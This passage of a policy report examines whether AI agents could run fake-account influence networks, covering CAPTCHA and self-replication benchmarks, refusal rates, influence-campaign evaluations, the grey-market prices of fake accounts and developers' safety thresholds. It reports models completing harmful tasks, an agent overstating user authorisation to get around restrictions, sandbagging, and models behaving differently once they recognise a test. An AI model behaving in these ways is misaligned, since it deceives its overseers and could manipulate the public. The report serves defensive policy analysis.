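| Answer and process both checked (eight types) | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

Opus 4.6 averaged 88% on the same eight types when only the answer counted. If it was about as accurate in the test with the process check, that check rejected nearly three quarters of its correct answers. This suggests that process checks are still a useful defence for websites after the puzzles become easy for models. But the main results include no human score, so it is unclear how many people would also fail, and a website can't use a check that turns away a large share of its customers.

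Scores also varied widely by puzzle type. Opus 4.6 solved every distorted-text puzzle and 98% of the sliders, but only 55.5% of the puzzles that require clicking icons in order. A website normally uses only a few types, so an operator's success depends heavily on which ones it uses. Even a mediocre score may be enough if the site allows several tries. An agent that passes 62% of the time has about a 95% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts, though a site can treat repeated failures as a sign of a bot.

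These models are several releases old, and newer ones would probably do better. But Song and colleagues did not try to reproduce a commercial website's full bot detection. A CAPTCHA is also a weak identity check, because passing it doesn't show whether the applicant already has 500 other accounts.

### RepliBench: identity checks, money and computing power

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without help. Its tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing stronger identity checks, the "know your customer" checks that financial services use. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, which fall into four families: obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, copying the model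 onto the new computers, and keeping access to them.

The Institute normally ran each task ten times per model and calculated the share of successes. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models were above 60%.

All of these tasks are simplified versions of real actions, run in a controlled environment. The Institute withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so readers cannot judge how closely the simulated identity check resembled a bank's. A model might pass a check that only requires filling in a form consistently but fail one in which an employee examines the documents. The Institute thinks models were unlikely to succeed at self-replication in real conditions.

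To self-replicate, a model would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete them all 13% of the time. That figure is much too low for an account network, which doesn't need a model to copy itself. The relevant skills are the early ones, obtaining money and computing power, and the Institute found that models were best at those.

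Most operators don't need a model to support itself, because they can pay the bills. Self-support would matter if an operator wanted no financial link to the network, or had abandoned it. Results outside the laboratory are much less impressive than those in tests, as the iLands agents' emails about their poor earnings suggest. In a simplified test, a model can get money by completing the right steps, but the iLands agents had to find someone willing to pay them.

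An agent looking for money may also break its operator's rules, as the one that wrote to Schneier could have done by forging a document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored from its own internal use, the model worked around restrictions to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Behaviour that rare could still occur daily across a thousand busy accounts, though Anthropic's staff were not asking agents to support themselves.

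### Harmful tasks on request

A model that is able to carry out a harmful task may still refuse to do it. *SafeArena* (2025) tested this with 250 harmful tasks on four realistic websites, 50 in each of five categories of harm. Each harmful task was paired with a harmless one. In an invented example, the harmful task might be to post a false health claim on a forum, and the harmless task to post a correct one. A model sorted the attempts into four outcomes: immediate refusal, later refusal, failed attempt and completion.

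GPT-4o completed 22.8% of the harmful tasks and 34.4% of the harmless ones. If the two sets were equally difficult, refusals stopped only about a third of the harmful tasks it could have completed, and it failed at many more because it lacked the skill. Lack of skill has become a weaker safeguard as agents have improved.

*AgentHarm* (2024) had already found that many models carried out openly malicious tasks without a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), which reused the test, reports that the public set has 176 items based on 44 tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. The agent uses simulated tools, such as one for posting on X. A human-written rubric scores the harm in each attempt from 0 to 1, so agreeing to a task isn't enough to score highly. The test measures refusals separately because a model that refuses half the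 tasks and completes the rest would average 0.5, the same as one that agrees to everything and does half of each task.

GPT-4o is now two years out of date, and Anthropic's own tests give a better idea of current models. One test consists of 112 malicious computer tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and "scaled abuse", which is the category closest to running fake accounts. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% of the tasks, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the other 16 it completed. The test was run without the extra filters that Anthropic applies to its released products.

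Newer models have not consistently refused more often. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 81.7% of the same tasks and Opus 5 refused 93.8%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. Mythos 5.1, which is newer and more capable than Opus 5, refused 85.7%. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

Models do better when a harmful request is short and plain. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In September, Mythos 5.1 declined 99.67% of the harmful ones, equivalent to one failure in 300.

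Mythos 5.1's failure rate rose to about one in ten when the harmful purpose emerged over a conversation. Anthropic wrote twelve scenarios and ran each ten times, with a simulated user who gradually asked for more. Not every failure was complete. In one case, the user wanted a list of political supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 kept declining, but it described how to make such a list while explaining why. An operator can start as many conversations as they like, though each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the misuse.

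### Running an influence operation from start to finish

In April 2026, Anthropic published its first test of whether a model could run a whole influence campaign by itself. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two scenarios on simulated social media platforms. The model had to discourage people from voting for a candidate in one and inflame divisions between social groups in the other. Each scenario had 70 criteria for success.

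Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of the model, which had less of the training that teaches it to refuse. This version met 59.5% of the criteria for voter suppression and 42.1% for polarisation. Anthropic concluded that the helpful-only version still needed a person to direct most steps and could not effectively manage personas or coordinate posts by itself. Outside evaluators got similar results. The fully trained model scored close to zero because it generally refused to start.

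In July, Anthropic made the test more realistic. The model had to find phone numbers and email addresses before it could open accounts. It could read replies to its posts and look at engagement figures. The platforms banned some of its accounts, and the operator could change the campaign's objective halfway through. The hardest level had more personas, more platforms and a longer campaign. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each level and reported the median score out of 32 for the hardest level.

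| Helpful-only model | Results published | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The April percentages are not comparable with these scores, because Anthropic changed both the tasks and the marking.

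This test covers all five jobs, including getting accounts, which the academic simulations provided in advance. Mythos 5.1's score of about 90% suggests that it did most of them well. No documented operation has earned a grade of "model" for every job, so the test automates more of the work than any operation investigators have found.

Anthropic had described the helpful-only Opus 5 as well below the ability needed for an autonomous operation. The company placed Mythos 5.1 in the range associated with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation, but called the result inconclusive. In the polarisation scenario, the two models were only 2.5 points apart.

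One of Anthropic's two reasons for caution was that the model had scored close to the maximum, so the test could no longer separate different levels of ability. This justifies a harder test but gives little reassurance about the model. Anthropic had already made the test harder less than six weeks before it published the Mythos 5.1 scores.

The second, stronger reason is that Claude played the people whom the campaign was trying to influence, so the score, like those from the academic simulations, is weak evidence of how well the campaign would persuade real people. The simulated platforms may also have been easier to deceive than real ones, since they imitated bans and rate limits but not everything a platform's investigators do.

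Outsiders can't easily check such results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some headline results in the documentation for an earlier model depended on internal methods or settings that the public can't use, and noted that this is common across the industry. Unlike its description of the April influence test, Anthropic's description of the September test doesn't mention outside evaluators.

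### Why ability and risk need different tests

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Suppose two models each complete 1% of a set of harmful tasks. One never refuses but is too weak to do better. The other could complete 90% but agrees to only about one task in 90. They look equally safe, but if someone gets around the safeguards, the second model will complete 90% of the tasks. This is why Anthropic measures ability without refusals.

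The same score would exaggerate the risk from the released model, because most users can't get the helpful-only version. To estimate that risk, a developer has to test the model with its safety training, filters and monitoring in place, preferably against people trying to get around them.

The UK AI Security Institute has done this kind of testing and found weaknesses in every system it examined. The expert work needed to break two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. One model was much harder to break for requests about biological weapons than for other harmful requests, so good protection in one area doesn't show that a model is equally well protected against requests for help with influence operations. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models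 resisted attacks.

Developers' influence tests also make refusal fairly easy because the task is recognizable as voter suppression. Real operators often make requests that look ordinary, as the Kenyan campaign and the dating-app studio did. The cases that Anthropic published in September involved released Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. A model can therefore refuse nearly 100% of the time on the end-to-end test and still be misused a good deal in practice.

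A closed model's refusals are even less informative about open-weight models. The Institute reports that people can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and cheaply, as the groups in the 2026 campaigns reportedly did. For copies without safeguards, only the ability score matters. The Institute estimated in late 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap still holds and applies to influence campaigns, an open-weight model could match Mythos 5.1's September score between January and May 2027.

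That forecast is crude, and the gap may be wider for some of the work. The eight-month estimate came from METR's measure of longer tasks, and running a campaign for several weeks is a long task. CAPTCHAs may be another weak point. In tests by Song and colleagues, the three models from Chinese developers averaged only 9% to 20% on clean pages. Operators may not use these models, but an operator whose model scored that low would have a good reason to buy accounts, as IntelEye did.

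### Whether a model recognises the test

All these results could be misleading if models behave differently when they recognise a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that models can often tell tests from real use, which makes test scores a weaker basis for policy than many rules assume.

A model that suspects a test could make the released product look safer or less safe than it is. It might refuse a request that it would accept from a real customer, or agree to run a voter suppression campaign because it has noticed that the voters are not real. A model could also deliberately do badly to hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

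The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It found no case in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming, although a few models noticed the test and behaved differently. If the search caught every case, this result would suggest a true rate below about 0.1%. But the search relied on an automated monitor, and the Institute found that models can sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to escape such monitors. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which could make this kind of search less reliable.

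Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 on influence, so it can't have sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) by much. Sandbagging is a greater concern for low scores, including those on CAPTCHAs, but the mistakes there look unintentional. Agents often identified the right target and then clicked or dragged in slightly the wrong place.

A model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem when measuring refusals, because the fully trained model refuses almost every influence task in a simulation that it may well recognise as a test. Records of real use, such as the dating-app conversations, are better evidence of how a model behaves with customers, but a developer can collect them only after releasing the model.

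## The supply of fake accounts and the checks at sign-up

Agents pass some identity checks in tests, but an operator that can buy accounts, as IntelEye did, doesn't need its agents to pass them. Accounts on most platforms cost so little that opening them can hardly be what limits an operation, although keeping them open may be.

### What an account costs

Most platforms text new users a code to enter, to confirm that a person with a phone is signing up. A grey market sells these verifications to people who want accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of one verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July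 2025.

| Country (average across platforms) | Price | Platform (average across countries) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok and LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify and Grindr | $0.08 |

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index weights its average prices by how much stock sellers have at each price, according to its *Methodology*. If one seller has 900 verifications at 5 cents and another has 100 at a dollar, the index price is 14.5 cents, compared with a simple average of 52.5 cents. The weighted price is probably close to what a bulk buyer would pay.

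Verification codes bought from sellers don't always produce a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one big seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If buyers must also pay for codes that fail, a ten-cent code costs about 48 cents per working account from the first seller and 11 cents from the second.

The researchers also looked at prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts, but the researchers found no link for Facebook or Instagram. They think this is because Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show a phone number, so an operator needs numbers from the country that is voting, whereas a Facebook account from any country will do. This explanation is reasonable, though prices could also have risen because supply fell. The 15% rise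 adds only about $150 to the price of 1,000 WhatsApp accounts.

### What €252 bought in 2025

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports a test of what platforms do about fake accounts once they are active. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has run this experiment repeatedly since 2019. Between September and November 2025, the team opened 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts, and paid ten sellers to promote them. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered about 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views.

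The team reports a cost of €252, or nearly 400 reactions per euro. It reports the same total for a separate test with advertisements, whose two parts cost €130 and €121, so one of the totals may be a mistake.

The researchers checked the posts after four weeks and the accounts after five.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still online |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
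| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |

The average removal rate was 50%, up from 13% in 2024. Without VKontakte, a Russian network, it would be 43%. On VKontakte and Bluesky, most of the fake likes and comments stayed up after the accounts that made them were gone.

These accounts sold reactions to anyone who paid, so they are probably easier to catch than a persona that works for one client and talks to real people. The rates may therefore overstate how many agent-run personas the platforms would remove. Even when the team reported a sample of the surviving accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them.

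The team also wrote a fixed script to open accounts, and it worked on four of the seven platforms. Facebook and Bluesky suspended its accounts immediately. So a script can open accounts without an AI model where sign-up checks are weak.

### A thousand accounts for a month

Suppose an operator wants to keep 1,000 accounts on X active for 30 days. At ten cents per verification, verifying them costs $100. If only one account in ten works, as at IntelEye, the operator needs 10,000 verifications, which cost $1,000.

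At the Internet Research Agency's rate, people would spend 750 hours a day on the accounts, or 22,500 hours in the month. Their labor would cost $67,500 at an assumed wage of $3 an hour.

Based on average spending on iLands, computing for the agents would cost roughly 23 cents per agent per day, or $6,900 for the month. Seven hours of supervision a day, as in the earlier example, would add $6,300 at an assumed $30 an hour.

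| Cost | Run by people | Run by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, if one in ten works | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Daily work | $67,500 | $6,900 |
| Supervision | Not counted separately | $6,300 |
| Total | $68,500 | $14,200 |
| Accounts as a share of the total | 1.5% | 7% |

The saving depends on how the agents work. The Russian agency expected about six posts or comments per account per day. At the 57 cents per task that researchers paid in 2025, an agent that used a browser for each one would cost $3.42 per account per day, compared with $2.25 for the worker. Newer models may be cheaper, but an operator still has a good reason to have a model write the posts and a script publish them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built such a system, and it posted on all seven platforms without anyone intervening after setup.

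AI agents mainly lower the cost of the daily work of choosing actions, writing messages and staying in character. They save little on getting accounts, because sellers and scripts had already cut the price of an account to cents.

Accounts that last are harder to get. If X removes fake accounts at a steady rate and 82% are gone in five weeks, half are gone in about two. Keeping 1,000 accounts running for a month would then take about 1,470 replacements. These would cost only $147 if they all worked, but each would start without followers or a history. A persona that needs a month to win someone's trust would have a 23% chance of lasting that long on X, and a 97% chance at TikTok's removal rate. This may be why the established pro-Russian and pro-Chinese networks on X reuse old accounts.

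The measures below are separate from controls on the models themselves and apply whichever model an operator uses, including one on a private server.

### Phone numbers and documents

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. At the Japanese price, 1,000 verifications cost $4,930. That is about 7% of what the daily work would cost with human workers, but 37% with agents and a supervisor. Expensive accounts should therefore deter operators more as agents make everything else cheaper.

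In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, the businesses that hold SIM cards in bulk for the trade in fake accounts. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but sellers based in Russia kept serving other countries.

National rules don't stop someone from registering an account in a country where fake accounts are cheap and using it to post about an election in a country where they are expensive. The Cambridge team suggests that platforms show each account's country of origin, as X has begun to do, but concedes that many sellers offer a way around such labels. Messaging apps come closer to solving the problem because recipients can see when a message comes from a foreign number.

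Document checks are stronger than phone checks but place a greater burden on honest users. Some people have no identity documents, and a dissident may not want a platform to hold a copy of theirs. Reddit uses government identification where countries such as the UK and Australia require it, but calls it the least secure, least private and least preferred option, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*.

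### Limits and fees for new accounts

A platform can also slow registration, limit what new accounts can do, or charge for them. During the NATO centre's experiment, YouTube asked for extra phone verification and TikTok temporarily restricted registration from mobile devices. Schroeder and colleagues suggest symbolic subscription fees. A fee of $1 per account would cost the operator of 1,000 accounts $1,000, ten times the price of the verifications.

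Sign-up fees should work better against spammers with thin margins than against state campaigns, because a government could easily pay them. Fees also exclude people who can't pay online, and a payment can identify someone who wanted to stay anonymous. Limits on new accounts have a similar drawback because they apply to every newcomer, including a witness who joins to report what just happened.

Reading anonymously is becoming harder too. *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* (McKay, 2026) reports that in October Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a "primarily logged-in experience". He said this was needed to personalise the site. If it leads many readers to open accounts, fake registrations will also be harder to pick out among the real ones.

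### Detecting accounts that act together

Detectors of coordinated behaviour flag accounts that resemble each other more than independent people's accounts would. If two accounts each share 20 of the 1,000 links popular on a given day, they would have less than one link in common on average by chance. Fifteen in common would be suspicious, but two members of the same political party might also share that many.

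Meta already finds networks partly in this way. Schroeder and colleagues want regulators to require continuous detection and public audits, because platforms may be reluctant to remove fake accounts, which inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They suggest that advertising markets or app stores drop platforms that don't comply. They acknowledge that a government could use such a mandate to punish platforms it dislikes.

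A detector's mistakes harm honest users. If 1% of a million accounts are fake, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones will flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 real ones. Banning them all would remove more real accounts than fake ones. Members of a genuine protest movement would be at particular risk because they post about the same thing at the same time. Asking flagged accounts for further proof that they are real does less damage than banning them.

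Agents may also learn to make their accounts look independent of one another. In the NATO centre's study, Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, compared older and newer ones and found that the newer ones interact less with each other and more with prominent real users, posting comments that fit the conversation. In discussions of the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra classed 22% of 3,622 profiles as inauthentic, though that figure depends on the company's own classifier.

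Schroeder and colleagues expect this kind of adaptation and argue that detection should aim to make manipulation riskier and more expensive, since detection cannot prevent it altogether. The accounts also cannot become fully independent, because an operator who wants a thousand personas to create the impression of a consensus needs them to agree about something at roughly the same time.

The same article proposes optional "AI shields", which would label suspicious posts and let users hide them. Scoring posts on the user's own device would protect privacy. But if the shields pooled users' feedback, a swarm could report its opponents as bots and approve its own posts.

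### Shared monitoring

Evidence about a single operation is often split between organisations, as it was for the Iranian accounts that posed as Americans. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory" to bring it together. Universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies would agree on standards of evidence, combine technical data with journalism and whistleblower reports, and publish verified incidents that regulators could act on.

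An earlier, more ambitious draft by Schroeder and colleagues proposed an observatory backed by the United Nations and called on companies to disclose within 24 hours whether an account was human or automated. The published version asks platforms to disclose promptly when they have flagged an account, with a process for correcting errors. This request is more realistic, because a platform often knows only that an account looks suspicious.

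The observatory would depend on data from platforms that have been cutting researchers' access. The article proposes asking for narrowly defined data that protects privacy, which vetted researchers could use in a controlled setting. It also recommends measures against the market, such as denying revenue to content that swarms spread and publishing audited figures on bot traffic. The NATO centre wants financial investigators involved too. Latvia's financial intelligence unit could reliably trace only four of the experiment's ten cryptocurrency payments, but one seller's address had received about $265,000 in 26 months.

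### Proof that an account belongs to a distinct person

A personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person who has not already received one. An issuer checks this once, for instance by scanning the applicant's iris. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their name. *Verifying Humanness* (2025) describes the cryptography used, which includes digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs (a way to prove a statement without disclosing the information behind it).

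To limit people to one account per website, the software can derive a different code for each site from the same credential. If someone tries to open a second account on a forum, the forum receives the same code again and rejects the sign-up. A dating site would receive a different code, so the two sites could not tell that they have a user in common.

The best-known version is World ID, which uses iris scans. It comes from World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World announced new or expanded integrations with Zoom, Tinder, DocuSign, Okta and Shopify in April 2026, but had struggled to persuade ordinary people to sign up. A site that required World ID would therefore turn away most of its users.

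Albergotti (2025), in *Reddit considers iris-scanning Orb developed by a Sam Altman startup*, reported that Reddit was in talks about World ID. Reddit announced a milder policy in March 2026, under which only accounts that behave suspiciously have to show that a human is present. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* adds that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail and would start with methods on the user's own device, such as passkeys. A passkey is a login credential that the user typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Reddit says a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something", so one person could use passkeys to pass the check on many accounts.

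Schroeder and colleagues warn that proof of personhood is "no panacea" because millions of people online have no identification, biometric data creates privacy risks, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. They still consider stronger proof of origin one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously and periodically re-verifying them.

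With one credential per person, an operator would need 1,000 people for 1,000 accounts. If each person charged $10 for the use of a credential, the accounts would cost $10,000, a hundred times the current price on X. But a credential doesn't prove that the person who obtained it writes the posts. The dating apps' gig workers could have passed such a check and still let software draft their messages.

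### Agents that declare themselves

A website can ask agents to identify themselves instead of asking people to prove they are human. Cryptographic signatures make an agent's identity hard to fake. The agent's owner publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the public key to confirm who sent it. The site could then admit agents from known owners, limit how many accounts each owner has, and complain to the owner when an agent misbehaves.

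Reddit now has a simpler form of declaration, an "[App]" label for automated accounts that follow its rules. Labels and signatures are little burden for legitimate developers, but people could no longer have an agent act for them anonymously if the signature had to name them.

Hostile operators will not declare their agents, but declaration still helps indirectly. Once honest operators have an easy way to declare theirs, a site can treat undeclared automation as a violation without judging what the account posts. The site must still detect the automation, so declaration supplements the other checks and can't replace them.

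### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, even though the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The only transitional period gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output (William Fry, *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

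The Act doesn't use the word "agent", as Conventus Law points out. But under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The Commission lists AI bots on social networks among the systems covered and does not exempt open-source systems. A company that only publishes a model for others to build on is not covered. But an operator who used that model to build a network of personas aimed at French voters probably would be, even if they were based outside the EU.

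The rule also exempts messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent. The European Commission warns that a message does not qualify just because a person could have reviewed it. The dating apps' gig workers tapped one of three suggested replies, and it is less clear whether the exemption would cover messages sent that way if such a service operated in Europe.

A covert operator in Tehran will ignore these rules, and regulators cannot fine someone they are unable to find. The duty should have more effect on identifiable companies with customers and bank accounts, such as commercial sellers of influence, companion apps and agent platforms. A breach is also easier to prove than falsehood, because regulators need only show that a system talked to people without telling them what it was. Even openly artificial agents may fall short of the guidelines if, like Arkady, they cannot name an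 owner.

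## Capability thresholds and the controls they would trigger

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer has to put particular controls in place before going further. It takes effect before the model is released, whereas sign-up checks apply when someone tries to open an account and Article 50 applies once a system is interacting with people. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published safety policies for their most advanced models. Several of the main rules in force in December 2026 cover manipulation or autonomy, but none appears to set a threshold based on how many accounts a model can keep running.

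### How a threshold works

A threshold has four parts: a stated ability, a test for it, a trigger, and controls the developer must put in place before continuing training or releasing the model. OpenAI applied all four to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

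OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, OpenAI decided on preliminary evidence that Astra might have this ability, and it tightened controls before it was sure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring whenever Astra used tools and stricter isolation of its training and testing. Monitoring used roughly 20% of the computing it covered, and many experiments stopped until they met the new standard. Some of this was also a response to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first at that level, and still released Astra later that month.

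Test scores are rarely enough to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a test result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better tools may later get more out of the same model. A low score can help rule out a level, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so staff also consider outside experts' views and the test's reliability.

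Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below the dangerous capability level to give itself some warning. Suppose a score of 80 marks that level, and models typically gain 10 points between full assessments. An alert at 70 would start a closer review before a model reached 80.

### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI's original framework, from late 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk, but the company dropped that category in April 2025. According to The Decoder, OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. When it announced *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

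The risk from a network of fake accounts is unlikely to meet all five criteria. It is clearly plausible, and the tests described earlier make it partly measurable. But people ran such networks long before language models, the harm usually builds up slowly, and few of the documented operations did anything that most people would call severe. Because a risk must meet every criterion, OpenAI could leave this one out even if it thought the danger was real.

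Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework divided safety experts. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks. OpenAI moved autonomous replication and long-range autonomy (the ability to pursue a goal over a long period) into "research categories". It studies these but has not attached the controls that come with a tracked category.

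OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework's definition of harmful manipulation includes influence operations, election interference and "other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion", which comes close to describing account networks. But the framework sets no levels for manipulation, though it sets three for cyberattacks and three for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing before release.

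A threshold for accounts might resemble the cyber levels. A model reaches the middle level if it gives small organisations a substantial boost by removing bottlenecks that keep them from scaling up their attacks, for instance by automating an operation from start to finish. The same definition would also make sense for account networks. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but the changes it described concern containing and monitoring powerful models, mainly during training.

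### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Under the current version, 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if interacting with it can consistently and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in specified high-stakes settings, and severe harm can reasonably be expected.

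When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company conducts a review and prepares a response plan. If the model has reached the capability level itself, the company develops safeguards, which may include monitoring, moderating customers' accounts and checking who the users are. It then tests the safeguards and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must accept that argument before the company releases the model externally. The company also recommends protecting the model's parameters against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, though not against the most capable states.

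Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level exploratory too. It argues against costlier security because harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and society can defend itself. Its assessment can also consider rival models, since releasing a model adds less risk if a competitor already offers a similar one with weaker safeguards. The frontierrisk newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but notes that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

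The research behind this level measures persuasion. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study that recorded people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without those instructions. The researchers then measured attitudes again, what people did, how often the model tried to manipulate them, and whether it succeeded.

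A model could do well on such a test but be very bad at keeping an account open, or do badly and still run a thousand accounts that make an unpopular view look common. The wording is also hard to apply to account networks. Someone who argues with a persona on X has interacted with the model, but it is doubtful that someone who only scrolls past a dozen fake comments has.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

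Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one concerns AI that can automate or greatly accelerate research. No threshold covers manipulation, replication or running accounts. The policy is about catastrophes, by which Anthropic means existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, so ordinary influence operations are well outside its scope.

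The policy is also less binding than it used to be. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but that the value of the change depends on what Anthropic and its competitors do next.

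Anthropic covers manipulation in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which sorts models into tiers for several risks, including harmful manipulation. The threshold in Anthropic's recent influence tests presumably comes from this framework. Those tests cover all five jobs, so Anthropic already measures many-account operation to some extent, as part of manipulation.

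Anthropic reports one score per scenario, which makes it hard to tell how well a model handles the accounts. A model that wrote excellent messages but lost most of its accounts might score the same as one that wrote dull messages and lost none, and a social media company would want to know which it was about to face.

### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers companies a way to comply with part of the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models on the EU market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The last means distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. A network of personas could do that, but the Code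 addresses the distortion and sets no limit on accounts.

Signatories choose their own thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Measure 4.1 commits them to "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk they identify. Measure 4.2, summarised in the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), requires them to base decisions about development, release and use on whether the risks are acceptable. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation does not appear to meet the first commitment, because its published framework has no levels for that risk. The published document only summarises the full framework, but OpenAI writes that it is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach.

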